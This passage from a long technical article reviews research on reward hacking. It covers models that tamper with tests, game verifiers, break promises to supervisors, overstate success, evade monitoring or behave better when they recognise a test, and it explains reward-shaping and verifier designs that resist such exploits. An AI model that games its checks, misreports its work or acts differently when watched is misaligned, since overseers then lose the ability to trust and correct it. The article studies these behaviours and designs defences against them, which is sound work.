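| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Quality of observations | Pandemic policy | Roughly constant | Fell slightly |

In the Riverraid experiment, the true reward was for staying alive while flying smoothly, and the training reward gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the training reward kept rising. The paper also lists an underweighted movement term in Riverraid among the cases where larger networks did no harm. If that is the same training reward, as it seems to be, then longer training caused a problem that larger networks didn't. One game is weak evidence,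 but it is a reason not to treat network size and training time as interchangeable uses of compute.

In most of the nine cases, Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the training reward and the true reward, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand would have had little warning. Chance also plays a part. In another Riverraid experiment, larger networks did better on both rewards, but some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and let them survive indefinitely without flying.

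### An exploit that fades and comes back

The most detailed step-by-step record of an exploit spreading in language models comes from *From Rebound to Remedy*, by Rui Wu and Ruixiang Tang. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. Wu and Tang left the tests open to tampering so that they could watch an exploit develop, and they say that production systems aren't usually set up this way.

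Until about step 10, a large share of rollouts tampered with the tests, but most attempts earned little reward because they didn't work. Between steps 10 and 25, the policy mostly stopped tampering and tried to solve the problems, with a low success rate. After about step 25, tampering returned in a form that worked, and it dominated the rest of training. The same pattern appeared in both models and across five random seeds.

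An engineer who looked at this run at step 20 would have seen tampering attempts falling and honest attempts rising, and might reasonably have stopped worrying. Reflection's growth equation would probably have missed the return of tampering too. Most tampering failed at the start, so its measured reward advantage would have been small or negative, and the equation would have forecast a decline. That forecast would have been right for about 15 steps. The measured advantage is an average over tampering that fails and tampering that works, and the working kind was presumably too rare at the start to affect the average.

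Wu and Tang suspected that the honest phase ended and tampering returned because honest work earned too little reward, and they tested this in two ways. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to tampering. The Llama model solved fewer problems and did go back. The second experiment is better evidence than the first, because making problems easier changes several things at once. In the second, they kept the problems fixed and capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and brought the exploit back sooner.

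The cap reduces the total reinforcement that honest solutions receive, without making the exploit easier or more valuable. Problems that are too hard have the same effect on honest solutions. The time until an exploit takes over therefore depends on the honest alternative as well as on the exploit, and a designer who chooses problems that the policy can't yet solve can shorten that time even if the verifier stays the same.

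Wu and Tang also suggest that honest attempts during the middle phase taught the models what a passing result looks like, which then helped them tamper more effectively. That's possible, but the cap experiment is some evidence against it. If the models needed that practice, cutting the honest phase short should have delayed the working exploit, but the exploit arrived sooner.

### Forecasting onset by simulation

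The onset of reward hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are exploits. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this step before a run begins. They collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, covering 33 training recipes, two loopholes and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model (0.6 and 4 billion parameters). The runs produced over 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 28 per run.

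How often a model uses the exploit before training is not enough to predict when onset will occur. Some policies that started with a higher exploit rate took substantially longer to reach onset, while some that rarely used the exploit at first quickly came to use it often. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times when Deng and colleagues changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per problem, and onset times varied even between repeated runs of the same recipe.

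This is consistent with the growth equations, which hold everything else fixed. In practice, two policies that differ in their starting exploit rate will usually also differ in how often they solve the problems honestly, and the rebound experiments suggest that the honest solve rate can matter just as much.

SimHack therefore simulates the whole recipe. It doesn't model the network's parameters at all, only how likely each behaviour is on each problem. The procedure goes like this:

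1. Run a few cheap reference runs on problems from the same pool, and record at every step which rollouts were correct, which were exploits and which were neither.
2. Fit an update rule to those records. The rule takes a batch of outcomes and gives the change in each problem's probabilities.
3. Sample rollouts from the untrained target model to estimate its starting probabilities on each problem.
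4. Simulate the target recipe. At each step, select the problems that the recipe would select, draw random outcomes from the current probabilities, and apply the update rule.
5. Repeat the simulation many times. The output is a distribution of onset steps, along with the full curve of exploit rates from each simulated run.

In simplified form, the update rule is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

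where $S_t$ is a table with a row for each problem and a column for each behaviour, $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes just drawn, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The $\alpha$ term strengthens or weakens behaviours in proportion to how common they already are, much as the growth equations do. The $\beta$ term can add probability where there was almost none. Without it, a problem on which the model never used the exploit would stay that way forever. Both terms depend on the entire batch, so an exploit that succeeds on one problem can become more likely on another. (The full version applies the update to logits instead of probabilities, and also accounts for the learning-rate schedule.)

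Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulator on ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for eight unseen recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. They also ran each recipe ten times, using five runs to measure the actual median onset and the other five as a baseline forecast. SimHack's predictions of the median were off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for the baseline. SimHack also ranked the recipes from earliest to latest onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

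A simulation can forecast onset better than real runs of the same recipe because onset varies too much for five runs to estimate it precisely. If medians behave roughly like averages here, even a forecast based on all ten runs would miss the held-out five by about half of 23.5 percent, or 12 percent. SimHack's error is already about that size, so most of what remains is probably due to randomness in the runs themselves, although with only eight recipes SimHack may also have been a bit lucky.

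A cautious engineer would care less about the median than about the early end of the distribution, such as the step by which 20% of runs will have reached onset. SimHack's advantage nearly disappears on that forecast, where its loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs.

The most useful application is choosing the order of the training problems. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to search for safer orderings of the same problems, then tested them in real training. The chosen curriculum delayed onset by 96.6 percent, so the model could train for almost twice as long before exploits took over, and its performance on the task improved. They also found that ordering problems from easy to hard makes hacking worse. This fits the rebound result, since that order puts the problems with the least honest reward last, though it isn't clear that this is the cause.

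Onset also comes after fewer steps when there are more rollouts per problem, plausibly because larger groups are more likely to include rare behaviour. An exploit with a 1 percent chance per rollout appears in about 15 percent of groups of 16 but 47 percent of groups of 64. Each step with groups of 64 uses four times as many rollouts, though, so the total compute before onset could still be higher.

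Delaying an exploit doesn't make it less rewarding. If the run has a fixed length and ends before the new onset, the delay may be enough, but a run twice as long would reach that onset. SimHack also can't forecast an exploit that nobody has seen in the reference runs. It needs a detector that labels exploits reliably, which is easier for code than for answers that a model grades against a rubric. The gap between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters is small compared with the gap between 4 billion and a frontier model.

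### Runs in which exploits barely spread

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to induce rapid reward hacking. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each paired with a verifier vulnerable to that exploit, and put hints in the problem descriptions. They then trained Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned the exploits very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

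EleutherAI measured hacking as the gap between the reward from the vulnerable verifier and the reward from a secure one. In its example run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The gap still overstates the hacking, because it includes honest programs with bugs that the vulnerable verifier's tests missed.

SimHack's models were smaller and from the same Qwen3 family, so limited ability doesn't look like the explanation. The variety of exploits is a more likely one. SimHack's recipes involve two loopholes, so success on one problem can reinforce a trick that works on many others. EleutherAI's 26 exploits average about 29 problems each, and learning one exploit helps with the others only if the model develops a general tendency to look for loopholes.

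EleutherAI suspected that Qwen3 models don't generalise in this way, and a later experiment supports the idea. It fine-tuned several models to imitate 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to look for exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS each found about 35 percent of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen3 did so in under 5 percent.

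This result is a problem for forecasters. It is easy to test before training whether a model can find an exploit when asked, but that test would have rated these two models as equally risky.

### Measuring an exploit before it appears

The exploit rate would be most useful to know at the start of training, but it is hard to measure that early because a single exploit may take thousands of rollouts to appear. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI tried to get around this by artificially making exploits more common and then correcting for the increase.

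The method relies on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits, collected the reasoning that this copy wrote, and gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model to continue. This produces exploits far more often than ordinary sampling. Each exploit then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write that opening by itself:

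$$\hat p(\text{exploit}) = \text{average of } \; E \cdot \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $E$ is 1 if the rollout is an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes the opening $y$, and $q(y)$ is the probability that the copy writes it.

The estimate failed as a measurement of the exploit rate. At the first checkpoint, it was 3 exploits per billion rollouts, while direct sampling found about 3 per 10,000. It was still five times too low when the true rate had reached 6.6 percent, and it later exceeded 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

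The trend in the estimates was much more useful. EleutherAI used it to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10 percent of rollouts. The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that an exploit that did emerge was ranked above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.90 using the first two checkpoints and 1.00 using the first three. Predictions based on openings written by an unrelated language model were no better than guessing.

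The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because there were only 16 cases, the models learned by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and most of the task was distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on something else. EleutherAI makes these points itself and calls the results inconclusive. I expect a real reinforcement learning run to be considerably harder, since the exploit may be one nobody thought to monitor.

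The estimates were so low because the openings all steered the model towards reasoning about exploits, but early in training most exploits didn't come from such reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of the 56 exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning before them. By checkpoint 44 this had fallen to 17 percent. EleutherAI says the early exploits look accidental and the later ones deliberate.

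### Reward-seeking over a frontier training run

If an exploit is a habit tied to one loophole, closing the loophole stops it. A model that works out what the verifier will reward and acts on that is harder to correct, because it can do the same with the next loophole. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, is one of the few to track it across the training of a frontier model.

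Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may do so automatically, without representing the reward process. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes good behaviour earns reward. Because watching the model's behaviour in training isn't enough to identify reward-seeking, the researchers had to change what the model believed.

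They did this by fine-tuning it on synthetic articles, papers and textbooks written as though some fact were true. One copy of the model read that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) while users or developers prefer ordinary loops. Another copy read the reverse. If $f$ stands for using list comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite}),$$

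with the users or developers always preferring whatever the grader doesn't. Reading a lot about list comprehensions might make any model use them more, but both copies read about them, so that effect should largely cancel out.

The team applied the test to several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap trended upward during training, while the gaps in conflicts between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation stayed small and comparatively flat. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing new documents, those gaps should have grown too, so that probably doesn't explain the trend.

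The effect went beyond coding style. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that the task requires it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. The gap between the two conditions therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

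Højmark and colleagues also checked that the test responds to known reward hacking. The grader gap for list comprehensions was 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Because this compares two versions of a model, it doesn't show how the gap changes during a run. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5 after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

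The o3 result shows that reward-seeking, a tendency broader than any particular exploit, can strengthen as reinforcement learning continues. Because the result comes from a single run without safety training, we can't use it to estimate how fast reward-seeking grows in general or how much of it remains in a released model.

### How often released models cheat

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models, trained with more reinforcement learning, cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares several tests. The coding company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks that can't be completed honestly, more capable models also cheated more, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On *SpecBench*, a test of long coding projects,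 more capable models cheated less. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set-up.

Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Rogero cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. Similarly, small models returned to tampering when honest solutions were scarce. A more capable model finds fewer tasks hard, so it may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks but more on tasks chosen to challenge it. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured exploit rates for 13 models, ranging from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

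The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) says that there were five models, tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked. Severe cases are less common in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overstatement of success in around 2 percent and severe evasion of monitoring in around 2 percent.

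The newest figures look much better for some developers. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the seven lowest rates all belong to models from those two companies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs.

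These results are consistent with the Security Institute's, because evaluators who run a model often enough will catch it cheating even if it cheats in only 1 percent of runs. But the results compare developers with one another, and don't by themselves show that cheating has fallen over time. A new model also won't necessarily have a low cheating rate. In November, Gray Swan published results for two of Google's Gemini 4 models within a week of each other, and the models cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs.

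There is some evidence that misaligned behaviour fell between generations of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls, in realistic workplace tests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The post also says that the largest improvements came in areas related to a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that there was about as much misbehaviour as before in more realistic environments.

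### Less cheating and more reward-seeking

The low cheating rate in Gray Swan's test and the growing tendency to seek reward in the o3 checkpoints can both be real. The simplest explanation is that the models differ. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, while Gray Swan tested finished products, whose developers may have closed loopholes, penalised cheating, or reduced reward-seeking itself.

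A more reward-seeking model can be more honest when it believes that the grader rewards honesty. In that condition, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 9 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the earlier, less reward-seeking checkpoint.

A rough calculation shows how much this could affect a test. Suppose a model believes in some fraction $b$ of the scenarios that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, and in the rest that it rewards honesty. Using Apollo's four figures, the earlier checkpoint would break its promise at a rate of $0.24 + 0.16b$ and the late one at $0.09 + 0.78b$:

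| Scenarios where the model believes completion is rewarded | Earlier checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 17% |
| 24% | 28% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% | 48% |
| All | 40% | 87% |

The late checkpoint looks better than the earlier one as long as the model expects honesty to be rewarded in more than about three-quarters of the scenarios. Safety tests seem especially likely to create that expectation because they are often recognizable as tests. The same model could do much worse in deployment or in a new training environment where it concludes that only the final result counts.

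This is a possibility, but Gray Swan's results don't show that it explains the low rates of GPT-6.2 Astra or any other model, and better training could produce the same numbers. Repeating the contrastive test on those models would help distinguish the explanations, because a model that had really stopped seeking reward should keep its promises whichever grader the documents describe.

The difference also affects what a developer can expect from more training against cheating. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising misbehaviour in a reward-seeking model may only update its beliefs about what is rewarded, without changing its preferences. The measured exploit rate would fall whether the training had changed the model's beliefs or its preferences, and the developer would find out which only when the model met a verifier it believed it could satisfy by cheating.

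## Writing a shaped reward that still favours the task

A designer can rule out some exploits before training starts by working out what each one would earn. The steps go in this order:

1. Write a reward for the outcome alone, with no guiding terms.
2. List the cheapest behaviours that would score well under the full training reward. Standing still, ending the attempt early, repeating one rewarded step and giving every prompt the same answer are good places to start.
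3. Compute by hand what each of them would earn, and what doing the task would earn.
4. If a cheap behaviour comes out ahead or close behind, add or change terms and redo the calculation.

Writing the reward that defines the task before adding any shaping terms gives the designer a fixed statement of the task to check the shaping against. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) separates this reward from shaping terms and concentrates on the former.

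### What the cheap behaviours earn

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

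Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions. Every move subtracts 1, reaching the goal from the last position is worth 100, and the shaping adds 3 for each move forward. A forward move therefore earns 2 and a backward move loses 1. Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Going forward and back earns 1 per cycle, so it reaches 106 after 212 moves, and the bicycle can still ride to the goal afterwards.

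The discount factor affects which behaviour is worth more. At the last position, the agent can take a reward of 100 immediately or step back and forth forever, which is worth $(2\gamma - 1)/(1 - \gamma^2)$, or about 49 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 499 when $\gamma = 0.999$. A designer who raises the discount factor because the task takes a long time can therefore make an exploit worth more than completing the task, without changing any reward term.

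The same arithmetic works for language models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward, which they made lopsided on purpose, gives these scores:

| Question | Refusing | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
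| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The reference response to an ambiguous question answers it with a brief safety note, but refusing earns 1.5 more reward. In the training set that includes ambiguous questions, refusing everything would earn an average of 0.72 per question, compared with roughly zero for answering everything. If a model is uncertain whether a question is risky or harmless, refusing earns more on average whenever its estimated probability of risk is above one in three.

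This reward also favours short, empty replies. It doesn't depend on the image or on whether the answer is right, and it subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 if the response is longer than five words. On a harmless question, an empty six-word reply earns 1.54 and a careful 100-word answer earns 0.60. A designer could find both problems in a few minutes, without training anything.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy alone

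The bicycle's problem was that it gained reward for approaching the goal and kept it when it rode away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write guidance that takes the reward back. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each situation is, and adds to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$ the term

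$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole rollout, these terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every situation in between appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the policy. The last term is zero if the designer gives every ending a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero when $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and doesn't change which policy is best.

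Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With $\gamma = 1$, moving from the third position to the fourth adds 3 and moving back subtracts 3, so the shaping rewards cancel over the loop. Each move still carries a penalty of 1, so the bicycle now loses 2 per cycle instead of gaining 1.

The guarantee can fail in two cases. First, the designer may leave out the $\gamma$ and use the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ in a discounted task. The gain of 3 then comes one step before the loss of 3, and discounting makes the loss slightly smaller, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ each loop nets 0.03 from shaping. The move costs outweigh that here, but the surplus grows with the scale of the potentials. Second, falling over may end the attempt in a state whose potential isn't zero. The final potential term then doesn't cancel, and the agent can earn more by falling over near the goal than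 by falling over at the start.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the whole reward can alter the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A common alternative, especially for robot reward terms, is to give the agent $\Phi$ itself at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes this direct form as rewarding the current state and the potential-based form as rewarding improvement. With Klassen's numbers, an agent that received $\Phi$ at every step could move back and forth between the last two positions and gain a net 13 every two moves. After 16 moves, it would have gained more than the 100 for finishing.

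A good potential approximates the best return available from each situation. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move earns a reward of -1 and goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time. They roughly estimated the number of moves remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. Klassen notes that if the potential matched the best return exactly, the best return under the shaped reward would be zero everywhere, which would make learning easy.

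### What a potential can't fix

The guarantee covers which policy is best, not whether training reaches it. Klassen points out that shaping shifts both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $-\Phi(s)$ for every policy. The shift therefore cancels in every advantage, and the policy gradient depends on the reward only through the advantages. With exact gradients, potential-based shaping has no effect on training, so a policy that would have stayed on an exploit for thousands of updates without shaping will still do so with it.

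The same goes for GRPO when it scores whole responses. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so a potential-based progress reward, summed over the response with zero potential at the end, adds the same constant to each total. Subtracting the group's mean removes this constant. A designer could add such a reward, see no change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that the potential was badly chosen.

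Shaping helps when the algorithm learns from individual steps, because a value estimate can then improve after each move, before the agent reaches a distant reward. The potential can also make the gradient estimate less noisy. But shaping can mislead the agent. Suppose $\Phi$ rises as the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks, and a wall stands between the agent and the goal. The agent gains reward as it approaches the wall and loses some of it when it walks around. The full route still has the higher return, but an agent that has never completed it has only experienced the loss from the detour.

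A potential also cannot repair a bad base reward, because it preserves whichever policy is optimal under that reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot on a five-by-five grid that can either vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the training reward comes from changes in that count. Osei added a potential that guided the robot to the nearest dirt and then, once it was carrying some, to the bin. The trained robot still covered two cells and delivered no dirt to the bin.

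The problem was predictable from a test Osei ran before training, using two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt reached an average sensor reading of 24.0 and delivered none of the 4 units. The policy that delivered dirt reached almost the same reading, 23.9, and delivered 3.6 units on average. Covering also takes one action, while delivery takes a sequence of them, so random exploration was likely to find covering first.

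### Penalties and hard limits

Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covered cell, and another 1 if the robot ended the episode still carrying dirt. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been covered, delivered or left in the robot's hands, so for every episode

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}.$$

In this environment, the cost exactly measures the gap between the training reward and the real objective. The training reward subtracted $\lambda$ times the cost, with $\lambda = 2$. If we ignore the potential and discounting, covering a cell earns $1 - \lambda$ and delivering its dirt earns 1. Any $\lambda$ below 1 would still give covering a positive reward, so a designer who uses a penalty has to know roughly how much reward the exploit earns.

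A hard constraint removes the need for that guess. The environment blocks the offending actions, or ends the episode, once the cost reaches a limit $K$. The identity then guarantees that deliveries are at least the sensor gain minus $K$ in every episode, however attractive the exploit is. Osei proves this but trains only with the penalty, so the experiment doesn't test the constraint.

With the penalty, the final policy covered no cells and delivered two of the four units. Osei says it also left no abandoned dirt, but the paper's own figures are a sensor gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since the robot covered no cells, that cost must be a unit that it picked up and never delivered.

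The improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone, either. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of actual cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards the original robot's. This fits the pattern of a trapped policy, because making the exploit unrewarding was not enough and the robot also needed examples of the better behaviour.

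The exact accounting works because the robot carries one unit at a time and each unit can have only one outcome. Most tasks aren't like that. A designer can still cap an exploit there if the program can recognise it as it happens, but the cap isn't guaranteed to close the whole gap.

### Graders that are harder to satisfy cheaply

With rubric-graded language models, there is often no single action to block, because the exploit is an answer that the grader scores too highly. The designer can instead change the grader's input.

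Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. They first tried two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation by itself. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was a pass-or-fail reward on targets with a planted behaviour. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

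A pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, was more robust. GRPO already compares scores within a group, so the benefit presumably comes from the judge seeing both transcripts together. An unsupported accusation should be easier to spot next to a careful investigation of the same model.

Pairwise grading still rewarded the low-effort behaviour of always raising the alarm, because an auditor that does so is never wrong if every target has a planted behaviour. Rosu and Wang found that they had to include targets with no planted behaviour to keep false accusations rare. With these targets making up half of each batch, their best auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, where Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. A designer who had put "give the same answer to everything" on the list of low-effort behaviours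 would have seen the need for those targets in advance.

For tasks with a checkable answer, the verifier can test the same answer on an altered case. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles that describe several trains and state which of them go east. The model must find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary verifier checks only that the rule labels the trains in the puzzle correctly, so a list naming the eastbound trains also passes. Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule that names particular cars, which a simple filter for lists would probably miss.

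Helff and colleagues' alternative verifier renames every train and car, leaves colours and other attributes alone, and checks the answer again. A general rule still passes, but a list of names in either form fails. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. When training used the ordinary verifier, scores under both verifiers rose together until around step 250, so a 200-step pilot run would have made the two verifiers look equally good. The scores then separated, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. When training used the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

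The new verifier needs its own list of easy behaviours that would satisfy it. Since renaming doesn't change attributes, a model could describe each eastbound train in full instead of naming it. That would pass both checks and wouldn't show up in the gap, but testing the rule on new trains would catch it. More generally, someone has to think of the right alteration for each kind of task. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026) applied altered cases across 15 reinforcement learning environments and detected gaming with 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall, but found that the alterations had to be adapted to each domain.

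Any list will miss some exploits. Gaia2, a set of tasks for AI agents on a simulated phone, has a verifier that compares the agent's state-changing actions, such as sending a message, with reference actions written by people. It checks details like email identifiers for exact matches and uses a language-model judge for free text. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against an early version of this verifier. In search tasks, where the only action to check is the message containing the answer, the agent learned to send increasingly complex code-like text. The messages contained no useful information, but their complexity caused the judge to accept them.

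Froger and colleagues added a general check on the style of the text, and report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking in later experiments. They don't give rates for before and after the change. They tested their verifier on 450 hand-labelled attempts, and 99 percent of the attempts it accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent for a language-model judge working alone. Those attempts came from various models running the benchmark, which is a weaker test than training a policy against the verifier, because training reinforces whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. They note a similar limit in their automated tests, which alter reference actions and so catch only behaviours that somebody anticipated.

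An added check of this kind is worth having, but it comes after the exploit, and someone has to read the outputs to know that it's needed. (Penalties based on monitors carry a further risk, since a policy may learn to avoid detection instead of dropping the exploit.)

### Whether larger models make the reward matter less

One might hope that a more capable model would do the task properly even under a poor reward. Yao and colleagues tested this with four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model and three rewards. The first is the lopsided one above. The second makes refusing ambiguous questions unattractive and adds up to 3 points for using the words of a reference answer. The third also rewards mentioning objects from a list of what the image contains. A larger model from the same family judged what share of the responses were hacking:

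| Model size (parameters) | Outcome only | With reference answer | With image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

On this measure, a larger model can make up for a poor reward, since the 8-billion-parameter model hacked less under the worst reward than the 2-billion-parameter model did under the best. But going from 8 to 32 billion parameters reduced hacking very little under the worst reward, and switching to the second reward cut it by about a third even at the largest size.

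Compared with the same models before reinforcement learning, average response quality under the outcome-only reward fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale at the smallest size and by 0.64 at the largest, where 54.9 percent of responses got worse. With the reference answer included, average quality rose from its starting level at every size, though 26.4 percent of the largest model's responses still got worse. The largest model's low hacking rate under the outcome-only reward therefore doesn't mean that the training was harmless.

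The third reward has more information than the second but did worse at all four sizes, which is less surprising given its formula. The keyword bonus depends on the square root of the fraction of listed objects that the response mentions. For a list of average length, 19 entries, naming one object earns 23 percent of the maximum bonus and naming four earns 46 percent, whether or not they are relevant to the question. In a separate experiment on charts, Yao and colleagues had a model judge whether the response was grounded in the image, and hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. They conclude that the verifier's reliability matters more than the amount of information in the reward. That seems right, but the task changed along with the verifier, so the comparison is less clean than they suggest.

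Helff and colleagues' tests of released models also separate the effect of model size from that of other kinds of compute. Across 1,000 train puzzles, GPT-5 used the shortcut 4 times, GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort 83 times and the still smaller GPT-5 nano 368 times. The larger models solved more puzzles without the shortcut, so they needed it less. But letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer made it use the shortcut more often, from never at low effort to 32 times at medium and 83 at high. Longer training had a similar though much smaller effect in the open Olmo models. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never used the shortcut, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same set-up but longer reinforcement learning, used it 13 times.

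## Gait exploits in walking robots

The simplest exploit for a legged robot is to stand still. A standing robot doesn't fall, uses little energy and moves smoothly, so it satisfies most of a typical walking reward without going anywhere.

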